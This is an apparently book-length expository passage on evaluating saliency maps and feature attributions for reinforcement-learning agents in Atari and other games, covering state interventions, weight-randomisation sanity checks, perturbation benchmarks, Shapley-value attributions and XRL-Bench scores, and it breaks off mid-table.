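A game program records where everything is, draws the screen from that record, and passes the screen to the network. Saliency methods blur or paint over part of the screen after the game has drawn it, so the network may receive a screen that the game could never draw. Changing pixels also doesn't necessarily change anything a player would recognise, such as a tunnel or an enemy.

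Atrey and colleagues changed the game's state instead. They used Toybox, software described by Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), which reimplements Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that a researcher can pause a game, edit its state and resume play. They sorted interventions into three classes by what they change.

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
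| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding faint noise to the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player somewhere else |

The term "fat-hand" comes from research on causation, where it describes an intervention that unintentionally alters other things that matter. Whether a change is fat-hand depends on the claim being tested as well as on the change itself. Sliding Breakout's wall sideways keeps the tunnel, so it fairly tests whether the agent recognises tunnels. But it also changes the distance between the tunnel and the ball, so it would be a fat-hand test of whether the agent recognises tunnels close to the ball.

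They also proposed a template for claims: a set of concepts is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. In Breakout, for example, the claim might be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in it moving the paddle to hit the ball there. The template requires researchers to name a behaviour that others can look for. The representation itself remains unobserved, and the tests below infer it from how saliency responds when the game changes.

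### Moving the tunnel

The agents in all three tests trained for 40 million steps with A2C, a common actor-critic algorithm. In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues took a frame in which the tunnel was highly salient, then slid the wall of bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the salient patch should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it faded when the wall moved left and grew stronger when the wall moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. It also did not return when they mirrored the bricks, either alone or together with the ball and paddle.

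These results are example maps without statistics. They count against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they appear, because the saliency depended on the tunnel's location. The agent may have learned something about one part of the screen rather than about tunnels in general.

It is less clear whether the map was at fault. Tosch and colleagues tested the behaviour directly, using an agent trained by a different algorithm. For each brick, they removed the rest of its column, so that only that brick blocked the tunnel, and timed how long the agent took to hit it. The agent hit the bricks in one central column very quickly and those in the column to its left somewhat more slowly. The other bricks all took about equally long, apart from some at the upper left. The agent sent the ball to the same places whatever the board looked like. If the A2C agent also played this way, its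 policy was lopsided, and a faithful map of it should be lopsided too.

Atrey and colleagues did not measure where their agent sent the ball after each shift, so we can't tell from their result whether the saliency map was faithful. It was if the agent ignored the moved tunnel, but not if the agent still aimed at it.

### Altering the displayed score

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Because the game always unfolds in the same way, the agent could use the score to track its progress, for example by turning left when the score reached a particular number. Atrey and colleagues therefore tested whether the agent used the score to guide its route.

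They altered the displayed score in four ways and averaged the results over 50 runs of up to 1,000 time steps each. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its level in the unaltered game. For each kind of saliency map, they then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency.

| Displayed score | Object | Perturbation | Jacobian |
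|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The main text describes all but one of the object saliency correlations as statistically insignificant, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The mistake matters little, since even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation. Part of that correlation may be an artefact, because when an agent died early, the researchers froze its reward at the last value and set its saliency to zero, which could make both measures differ from those in the unaltered game at the same time.

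The test showed that a reader cannot tell from the saliency of the score how well the agent is using it. The maps looked much the same when the agent played well as when it ran into enemies. But the maps correctly showed that the score mattered, because changing it changed the agent's behaviour. Hiding the score may alter the network's output whatever number is displayed, and saliency does not measure whether the resulting action is good.

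The results also don't rule out the hypothesis that the score guides the agent's route. An agent that navigated by the score would get lost when the score was wrong, as this one may have done. An agent could also fail because the screen was unfamiliar, since a score that starts at 3,000 and counts down never occurs in normal play. Editing the game state ensures that the game draws the screen correctly, but not that the screen resembles those seen in training. A more specific test would show the score from a later point on the agent's usual route and check whether the agent makes the turn it normally makes there.

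### Moving the enemies

Atrey and colleagues also noticed that Amidar's enemies seemed more salient when they were near the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, they recorded each enemy's saliency and its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured saliency again. If the hypothesis is right, saliency should fall as distance grows, giving clearly negative correlations both in ordinary play and after enemies are moved.

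| Enemy | Object saliency, ordinary play | Object saliency, enemy moved | Perturbation saliency, ordinary play | Perturbation saliency, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

For object saliency, only the fourth enemy shows a noticeable relationship in the expected direction. The correlation of −0.298 reported for the second enemy is probably a misprint for −0.0298, because its reported p-value is 0.35, and a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would have a much smaller p-value. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship almost disappeared.

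They also report no correlation for the other two methods, but their figures for perturbation saliency contradict this. In ordinary play, all five correlations are negative and highly significant, so near enemies did tend to look more salient on those maps. The pattern mostly vanished when the researchers set the distance themselves, though a weak effect remained for the first enemy (p = 0.01). Something else that varied with distance, such as the player's place on its route, probably produced most of the pattern. The Jacobian results for moved enemies are zero in every cell, including the p-values, so they are not usable evidence.

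The test shows that salient nearby enemies are not enough to infer that an agent monitors how close they are. It does not show that the maps are unfaithful, because this agent may not have needed to monitor distance. Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching the original Amidar that its enemies travel in fixed loops, so an agent can survive by memorising a safe route. They also point out that an enemy on a fixed loop jumps back to its path after being moved, which makes moving it largely meaningless. Toybox also offers enemies that chase the player on sight. An agent trained against those would be a better subject for the same test, because distance would matter to its survival.

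### How far the results extend

Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses about agents trained with one algorithm in two games. They call their choice of model arbitrary and emphasize the method. They formed the hypotheses by watching saliency videos and picking out behaviour that was atypical, interesting or popular. Because the three are not a random sample of the 46 published claims, the failure of all three doesn't show what share of those claims is false.

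Their recommendation requires much less than that. They conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, useful for suggesting hypotheses that researchers should then test by other means. The tunnel and enemy tests provide a few clear cases in which a natural reading of a map was wrong, which is enough to justify this advice.

A harder assumption to defend is that saliency should stay the same when a change to the scene preserves its meaning. Atrey and colleagues reason that such changes should not affect a learned policy, but training does not guarantee this. An agent that always breaks through the wall at the same spot gets no practice with tunnels elsewhere, so its network may treat a mirrored board as an entirely new situation. A person would recognize the same tunnel in a different place, but the explanation is supposed to show whether the network does too.

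The remedy is to measure the agent's behaviour and its saliency under the same change. If the agent still aims at the moved tunnel but the saliency doesn't follow, the map has missed something the policy depends on. If the agent stops aiming at the tunnel and the saliency there fades, the map is working and only the researcher's interpretation of it was wrong. The Amidar tests are also incomplete. The score test recorded reward, which shows that play got worse but not which decisions changed, and the enemy test recorded no behaviour at all.

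### Saliency as a measurement

Later researchers have quantified saliency maps and compared them across many agents. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) computed perturbation maps for agents in six Atari games and compared them with a model of where expert human players look. Maps from agents that differed only in their random training seed had an average correlation of 0.924. The maps' correlation with human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards, and during training it correlated with the game score at 0.813 on average.

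These figures are evidence that the maps change with training in a regular way, but they are weaker evidence of faithfulness. Similarity to human gaze tests plausibility, and any quantity that rises steadily during training will correlate with the score. The untrained networks' correlation of 0.170 also suggests that part of the resemblance comes from the picture rather than from anything learned, which researchers can test more directly by randomising a trained network's weights.

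Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond directly to the criticism by Atrey and colleagues. They add up the saliency that falls on each object, average it over a fixed set of 50 inputs, and follow each object's share through training. Because they use the same inputs for every agent, differences in these shares between agents cannot come from the inputs. Their main saliency method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the network's output and divides the credit at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it.

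In Breakout, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60 per cent of the saliency in agents trained by DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action values, but only about 20 per cent in agents trained by A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. If saliency reflects what the agents depend on, changing the look of the bricks should harm the first two groups more. Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour and measured

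Δr = (reward after the change − reward before) / reward before

Δr approached −1 for the DQN and QR-DQN agents, which means they lost nearly all their reward, but stayed near 0 for the A2C and PPO agents. Recolouring the score display and the wall above it, which together covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent.

To find the cause, they then shrank the buffer of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN repeatedly train on. The bricks' share of saliency fell from about 60 to about 25 per cent, and the DQN agents became less vulnerable to the new colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. This is good evidence for the saliency profiles, because changing the training changed the profile and the behaviour together.

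A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls, in which the agent could not reach both. Which ball had higher saliency depended on how the researchers had assigned the rewards, and in 100 trials agents mostly went for that ball. Some agents kept playing the other ball even though it had never earned them a reward, and it still had some saliency in the profiles.

The claims that pass these tests are more modest than the tunnel claim. In Breakout, the tests show that some agents depend on the appearance of the bricks more than others do. In Atrey and colleagues' terms, recolouring is a distortion, since the bricks stay where they are. It can show that an agent fails when the bricks look different, but not whether the agent was using them to find a tunnel, predict a bounce or judge how far the game had progressed.

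The numbers also depend on the saliency method. In the Pong experiments, gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps placed more than 60 per cent of their saliency on the background, and they put more weight on the agent's displayed score than layer-wise relevance propagation did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that saliency from the paddle may spill onto the score when the two are close together. The overall differences between groups of agents persisted across methods, but a claim such as "the score receives 20 per cent of the agent's attention" would not hold across them.

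Researchers must also decide in advance which objects to count. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that this can obscure relationships such as distance and speed, which do not belong to any one object. The Amidar hypothesis about nearby enemies concerned distance, so a profile of each enemy's share of the saliency could not have settled it.

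## Testing whether saliency maps depend on the trained Atari agent

A saliency map for an Atari game usually highlights the ball, the enemies and the player's figure. These also stand out to anyone looking at the screen, so a method could produce convincing maps that hardly depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The tester erases what the network has learned, draws the map again and checks whether it has changed.

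### Randomising the weights

A network's weights store what it learns in training, and the test replaces them with random numbers. In the cascading version, the tester randomises the output layer first and then each layer below it in turn, drawing a new map after each step, until no trained weights remain. In the independent version, the tester randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest as trained. In both versions, the tester measures how similar each new map is to the original, for example by correlating the two maps' pixel rankings or by comparing small patches using structural similarity (SSIM).

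A saliency map should change when the agent's weights change, because it is meant to reflect them. In a linear policy, for example, the gradient is the weights themselves, so new weights give a new map.

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps for several image classifiers. Maps made from plain gradients changed as the team randomised the weights, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge filter, which doesn't use the network.

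For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how they compared the maps. After they had randomised much of the network, a viewer could still make out the bird from the original photograph in the map. The correlation between the original and new maps stayed high if they ignored the signs of the attributions, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that this multiplication carries the structure of the input into the map whatever the weights are.

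A companion test randomises the training data instead. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images. For a network trained this way on handwritten digits, Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

A method that fails this test is useless for debugging, because its maps would look the same for a broken network as for a working one. But a method can pass without explaining anything. For example, one that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, because its map would change completely whenever the weights changed.

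### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that, unless two maps are negatively correlated, pure noise gives the lowest expected similarity on SSIM and therefore the best possible result in the randomisation test. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise. Binder and colleagues also tested the methods by blurring the regions that each map ranked highest. The regions picked by Guided Backprop mattered more to the network's output than those picked by plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, although the randomisation test had ranked Guided Backprop below both.

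A faithful map may also stay similar after some layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them cannot make the network respond to it, and the lake should stay blank on the map. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, so randomising that layer may leave much of the output intact. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested Distance Explainer, a method for explaining similarities between items, by shuffling the weights of single layers. Shuffling any one of the first three layers reduced the correlation between maps to about 0.1, but shuffling only the fourth left it at 0.92. That could be a fault in the explainer, or the fourth layer may have little effect on what the network computes. To find out which, the tester has to measure how much the network's output changed.

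The task can also affect the result of the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a single digit on an empty background contains only one thing to highlight, so the maps for a trained network and a random one may both correctly highlight it. They added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. In their examples, Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object for each trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. They conclude that Guided Backprop's earlier failure may have been due to the task, and that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad.

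Atari screens have the same problem, since many show a few bright objects on a black background. We should therefore expect some similarity between the maps of a trained agent and a randomised one. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation affects the explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass, and this limit is sensible for agents too.

### Five ways to perturb the screen

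In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) compared five methods that alter the screen and record how the network's output changes. They trained deep Q-networks on Breakout and Space Invaders, which such networks play well, and on Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, which such networks play badly.

| Method | Change to the screen | Saliency |
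|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Covers a square patch with one colour | Drop in the chosen action's value |
| Noise Sensitivity | Blurs a small circle | Half the sum of squared changes in all the action values |
| RISE | Hides random parts of the screen, many times over | Average value of the chosen action, weighted by how visible the pixel is |
| LIME | Blacks out random combinations of regions of similar pixels | Each region's weight in a linear model of the chosen action's value |
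| SARFA | Blurs or covers a small area | Loss of preference for the chosen action over the others |

Noise Sensitivity is the perturbation method that Greydanus and colleagues used on Breakout. Puri and colleagues introduced SARFA in 2020, partly because they objected to a score that mixes all the actions together. SARFA first turns the action values into probabilities:

P(a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

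where the sum is over every available action b. It then calculates

Δp = P(a) before the change − P(a) after it

K = 1 / (1 + D)

saliency = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Here a is the chosen action, and D measures how much the probabilities of the other actions change relative to one another. If their proportions stay the same, D is 0 and K is 1. The last line is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is high only when both are high. An area gets a high score if changing it lowers the probability of a without much changing the relative probabilities of the other actions.

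SARFA can distinguish the two blurs from the earlier example, where the original scores for left, stay and right were 2, 1 and 0. The first blur changed them to 0, 1 and 2, and the second to 4, 1 and −2. Noise Sensitivity gives both blurs a saliency of 4, but SARFA's Δp is 0.58 for the first and −0.29 for the second.

### What the randomisation test found

Huber and colleagues randomised each agent's network from the output layer down and compared the saliency maps on 1,000 states per game. To check their similarity measures, they confirmed that pairs of random maps scored below 0.04 on average. Most methods depended on the weights about as much as the best gradient methods did in earlier tests.

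LIME did well on two of the three similarity measures but badly on the one that compares edges. Huber and colleagues think the bad result is probably due to the measure. LIME divides a given screen into the same regions whatever the agent's weights are, so the boundaries between regions stay in place even when the regions' importance changes.

Noise Sensitivity had a more serious problem, because randomising the output layer had little effect on its maps. That layer turns what the network has detected into action values, so a map that hardly depends on it is a poor guide to why the agent chose one action over another.

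Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find the cause. Covering the circles in black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. Measuring only the chosen action's value, as Occlusion Sensitivity does, made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

The mathematics supports their diagnosis. Let d be the change that a blur causes in the layer just below the output, and let W be the output layer's weights. Noise Sensitivity computes ½‖Wd‖², half the squared length of the resulting change in the action values. If W consists of independent random weights with mean 0 and variance σ², and there are n actions, the average result is

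½nσ²‖d‖²

So the patches that most disturb the layer below the output tend to keep the highest saliency, whatever the output layer had learned. When the formula counts only one action, random weights can make a patch's effect positive or negative, so the map changes much more.

If Binder and colleagues are right, this greater change does not prove that the modified maps are more faithful. But both versions used the same agents and blurring, so the comparison does show that the original formula caused the weak dependence. The value of a single action also still combines two kinds of information, a problem the modification does not solve.

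### The value of a state and the choice of action

An action value reflects how good the state is as well as how good the action is. Suppose an agent in Ms. Pac-Man gives turning right a value of 10 and turning left a value of 9. Covering the displayed score changes these values to 5 and 4, so the agent still turns right even though the value of doing so has halved. Covering a ghost instead changes them to 9 and 10, which lowers the value of turning right by only 1 but makes the agent turn left.

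| Object covered | New values (right, left) | Action | Occlusion Sensitivity | Noise Sensitivity | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5, 4 | Right | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Ghost | 9, 10 | Left | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |

The ghost is the relevant feature for explaining why the agent turned right, but Occlusion Sensitivity makes the score five times as salient as the ghost, and Noise Sensitivity makes it 25 times as salient. Both maps accurately show what affects the action values, but a reader could easily mistake them for explanations of the turn.

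SARFA gives the score no saliency because its probabilities depend only on the differences between action values. But SARFA doesn't measure exactly whether the action changes. If the values became 10 and 9.9, the agent would still turn right, but Δp would be 0.21.

To test the two kinds of information separately, Huber and colleagues estimated the advantage of the chosen action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − the average of Q(s, b) over all actions b

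The advantage of turning right is 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 on the intact screen and 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 with the score covered. With the ghost covered, it falls to 9 − 9.5 = −0.5.

### Uncovering the screen a little at a time

Huber and colleagues then measured faithfulness with an insertion test. They began with a completely hidden screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the screen, starting with the most salient. After each step, they recorded the network's output for the action the map was meant to explain. If the pixels marked as most salient are the important ones, the output should rise early, giving a large area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered.

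They ran the test with the chosen action's value and again with its advantage. They also hid the screen with either black or random noise, because earlier work had found such tests sensitive to this choice. These are the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man. Higher numbers are better, but only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Map | Value, black | Advantage, black | Value, noise | Advantage, noise |
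|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity, black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity, grey | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

Occlusion Sensitivity was best at finding the pixels that affect the value, and SARFA was best for the advantage. This fits the Ms. Pac-Man maps that Huber and colleagues looked at, where none of the SARFA maps highlighted the displayed score but maps from the other methods often did. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

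The ranking also depended on how the tester hid the screen. For the same agent, changing the patches in Occlusion Sensitivity from black to grey lowered its score in the black value test from 3.08 to 0.32, worse than a random map, but raised its score in the noise test from 0.54 to 2.98. A high score therefore partly reflects how similarly the explainer and the tester altered the screen. Perturbation tests of classifiers have the same weakness.

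The background in Ms. Pac-Man is black, so covering a ghost with a black patch amounts to deleting it, and the map shows which objects' presence mattered. The meaning of a grey patch is less clear. Some agents gave a completely hidden screen a higher value than the intact one, so the network's output on such screens may be a poor guide to how it plays.

The other games only partly support the ranking. With black hiding, SARFA also had the best advantage result in Frostbite and Space Invaders. In Breakout, versions of LIME did best on most of the tests, and results varied widely from state to state. With noise hiding, random maps did better than every method on advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders until Huber and colleagues tried the grey and blurred versions.

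Huber and colleagues had also tuned the methods to do well on the insertion test. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings and selected the best that took no more than about three seconds per map. This prevented a badly chosen patch size from making a good method look poor, but it favours the methods that can best adapt to the test. No method did well on all four versions of it. Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can show, in general, which part of the screen was most relevant to the agent's decision. Researchers first have to decide whether they are asking about the choice of action or the value of the state, and which changes to the screen matter to them.

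### Separate explanations for separate questions

Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), a framework by Beechey and colleagues, requires researchers to decide from the start what they want to explain. It calculates separate attributions for the agent's behaviour, the outcome and the prediction of the outcome. If covering the score cuts the value estimate from 10 to 5, the prediction changes. If covering the ghost makes the agent turn left, its behaviour changes, but the outcome changes only if turning left leads to a different return.

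All three attributions are Shapley values. Let v(C) be the quantity to be explained when only the features in the set C are known, and let n be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum is over every set C of the other features, and |C| is the number of features in C. The second bracket is the change from revealing feature i once the features in C are known. The first is the proportion of orderings in which exactly those features come before i. With two features, there are only two orderings, so

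φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

where ∅ means that neither feature is known. Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only way of dividing credit that meets four conditions. The credits must add up to the total change from knowing nothing to knowing everything. Features that make the same difference in every combination must get equal credit, and a feature that never makes a difference must get none. If two games are added together, the credits must add up in the same way.

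Car A, a self-driving car, uses only the direction on road signs and turns at random when it can't see one. It loses 1 point for every move and gains 10 on reaching its destination. At the first junction, the sign reads "right, 10 miles". Both turnings lead to the destination in two moves, so the return is −1 − 1 + 10 = 8 either way. At the second junction, the sign reads "left, 2 miles". Turning left gives a return of −1 + 10 = 9, while turning right takes the car off the map for a return of −1. If the car can't see the direction there, its expected return is (9 − 1)/2 = 4.

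| Quantity explained | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither known | Credit to direction | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First junction: probability of turning right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First junction: expected return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Second junction: probability of turning left | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second junction: expected return | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

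At the first junction, direction gets a credit of ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 for the probability of turning right and ½(8 − 8) + ½(8 − 8) = 0 for the return. Direction fully explains why the car turned right, but it has no effect on the outcome. At the second junction it affects both, and its credit for the return is ½(9 − 4) + ½(9 − 4) = 5.

The attribution for predictions is different again. An observer who knows the route but can't see the sign would estimate the return as 8.5, the average over the two junctions. The observer could identify the junction from either the direction or the distance alone. At the first junction, this lowers the estimate to 8, so the direction and the distance each get a credit of −0.25, half of the change.

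Several earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's value function, which explains predictions but can miss what matters most. Beechey and colleagues give an example from noughts and crosses, in which a perfect player faces a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the expected return is always zero. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the player must block it or lose. The prediction attribution is zero for every square, because the return never varies and no square helps to predict it. The outcome attribution gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, because a player who couldn't see them might fail to block the line.

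The same feature can get credits of opposite signs. Beechey and colleagues also trained an agent on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with codes of two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct, which leaves AB and BA as possible codes. This clue gets positive credit for the agent's next guess and for its return, because it helps the agent choose. It gets negative credit for the predicted return, because learning that neither letter was correct would have left only one possible code. A reader who mistook the explanation of the predicted return for an explanation of the actual return would conclude that the clue had harmed the agent.

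People can misread an attribution even when it is precisely defined. Beechey and colleagues report that in an earlier paper they accidentally swapped the attributions for a taxi's two coordinates and then interpreted the swapped figures. They say they misread the figures because they focused on a few combinations of features, whereas a Shapley value averages over all of them. They advise treating causal readings of the attributions as hypotheses that need further tests.

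Exact calculation is also impractical for Atari because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. Beechey and colleagues describe a 16-square version of Minesweeper, which has 65,536 sets, as near the limit of exact calculation. The Atari agents in Huber and colleagues' benchmark received 28,224 pixel values at each step. Averaging the attributions over the states an agent visits does not give a simple summary either, because the average credit of every feature is exactly zero for behaviour and predictions.

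The credits in the table also depend on the stated rule for what car A does when part of the sign is hidden. Without such a rule, SVERL usually averages the policy's actions over matching states. It would then split the credit equally between direction and distance for both car A and car B, which can navigate by either, because the two cars take the same turns whenever the whole sign is visible. Randomising a network's weights would normally change its actions and therefore these credits, so SVERL would probably pass Adebayo and colleagues' test even though it would not distinguish the two cars.

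## Scoring explanations by masking the state in XRL-Bench

Many agents receive a short list of numbers instead of a screen image, so a tester can hide a single feature, such as a cart's speed, without deciding which pixels belong together. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) built *XRL-Bench* on this idea at Fuxi AI Lab, part of the Chinese games company NetEase. The benchmark scores feature attributions automatically. It leaves out human ratings because they vary with the raters' skill and because people tend to prefer simple explanations.

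### Stored policies and seven explainers

Xiong and colleagues trained a competent policy for each of six games, ran it, and stored the policy with the states it encountered and the actions it took.

| Environment | State | Actions | Stored states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty | 520 numbers | 52 | 18,889 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 numbers | 4 | 219,392 |
| Cart Pole | 4 numbers | 2 | 125,228 |
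| Flappy Bird | 12 numbers | 2 | 129,248 |
| Breakout | Image | 4 | 3,776 |
| Pong | Image | 6 | 4,000 |

The policy for Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game by NetEase, comes from an actor-critic algorithm. The other five policies are deep Q-networks. XRL-Bench stores the policies and states, so researchers can test every explainer on the same cases and score a new method without training an agent.

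The benchmark has seven explainers for tabular states, including Greydanus and colleagues' perturbation saliency and SARFA, both adapted from images, and TabularLIME, a version of LIME. Integrated Gradients moves in steps from a baseline input to the actual state and adds up the gradients along the way. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by passing credit backwards through the network, and GradientSHAP combines ideas from SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For images, the benchmark offers these methods except TabularLIME.

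Xiong and colleagues developed the seventh explainer, TabularSHAP. It trains a large set of decision trees on the stored states and actions to imitate the policy, then calculates SHAP values for the trees. In Dunk City Dynasty, it took 0.003 seconds per state, while GradientSHAP and TabularLIME took around 10 seconds.

### The five scores

Two of the scores measure how often the policy keeps its action when the tester masks part of the state. For AIM (accuracy on important features masked), the tester sets the k highest-ranked features to zero and runs the policy again. A low AIM is good because hiding important features should change the action. For AUM (accuracy on unimportant features masked), the tester does the same with the k lowest-ranked features, and a high score is good. Xiong and colleagues describe AUM as measuring disparity between the outputs, but their tables treat higher as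 better, which makes sense only if AUM measures agreement.

The earlier cart policy adds the pole's lean to three times its rate of turn and ignores the cart's position and speed. In this example, it pushes right if the total is above zero and left otherwise. The pole is leaning left (−1) but turning right (2), so the total is −1 + 6 = 5 and the policy pushes right. Explainer A ranks the features in the order rate of turn, lean, speed, position. Explainer B ranks lean first and rate of turn second. The table shows the policy's action after masking.

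| Features masked | A, most important | A, least important | B, most important | B, least important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Left | Right | Left | Right |
| 3 | Left | Right | Left | Left |
| Share still "right" | AIM = 0 | AUM = 1 | AIM = 0.33 | AUM = 0.67 |

Explainer A gets the best possible result on both scores. Explainer B scores worse because the policy still pushes right when only the lean is masked, and pushes left when everything except the lean is masked. XRL-Bench repeats this test for many states and reports the area under the curve over all values of k, or over every tenth value for images.

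The next two scores are PGI and PGU, which OpenXAI also uses:

PGI = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ], with noise on the k highest-ranked features

PGU = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ], with noise on the k lowest-ranked features

Here x is the state, x′ is the noisy copy, f is the policy's output for the action in question, and E is the average over many noisy copies. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU.

The last score, relative input stability (RIS), compares the explanation e of a state with the explanation e′ of a nearby state:

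RIS = max over x′ of ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max( ‖(x − x′)/x‖, ε )

The divisions inside the bars are done feature by feature, and ε is a small number that keeps the denominator above zero. Lower scores are better, as with OpenXAI's measure of instability. OpenXAI compares only inputs with the same predicted label, but this formula as printed has no such condition, so it also penalises an explanation that rightly changes because the policy has switched to another action.

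### The ranking depends on the score

These are the results for the four tabular environments. Each cell gives AIM first, then AUM.

| Explainer | Dunk City Dynasty | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.214 / 0.894 | 0.116 / 0.693 | 0.134 / 0.960 | 0.331 / 0.566 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.337 / 0.493 | 0.188 / 0.663 | 0.377 / 0.740 | 0.542 / 0.472 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.326 / 0.523 | 0.203 / 0.614 | 0.268 / 0.827 | 0.631 / 0.517 |
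| Integrated Gradients | 0.323 / 0.522 | 0.203 / 0.618 | 0.260 / 0.837 | 0.609 / 0.511 |
| SARFA | 0.361 / 0.709 | 0.388 / 0.363 | 0.602 / 0.558 | 0.593 / 0.573 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.364 / 0.687 | 0.382 / 0.353 | 0.556 / 0.574 | 0.584 / 0.565 |
| TabularLIME | 0.215 / 0.779 | 0.323 / 0.472 | 0.613 / 0.564 | 0.559 / 0.511 |

TabularSHAP leads in seven of the eight comparisons, although its lead over TabularLIME on AIM in Dunk City Dynasty is only 0.001. The tables give no margins of error and each environment has only one policy, so a gap that small doesn't show that TabularSHAP is better. The next table lists PGI first, then PGU.

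| Explainer | Dunk City Dynasty | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.905 / 0.662 | 5.258 / 4.895 | 0.452 / 0.522 | 3.019 / 1.685 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.790 / 0.712 | 5.988 / 4.321 | 0.651 / 0.324 | 2.970 / 1.759 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.766 / 0.690 | 5.963 / 4.317 | 0.655 / 0.312 | 2.953 / 1.792 |
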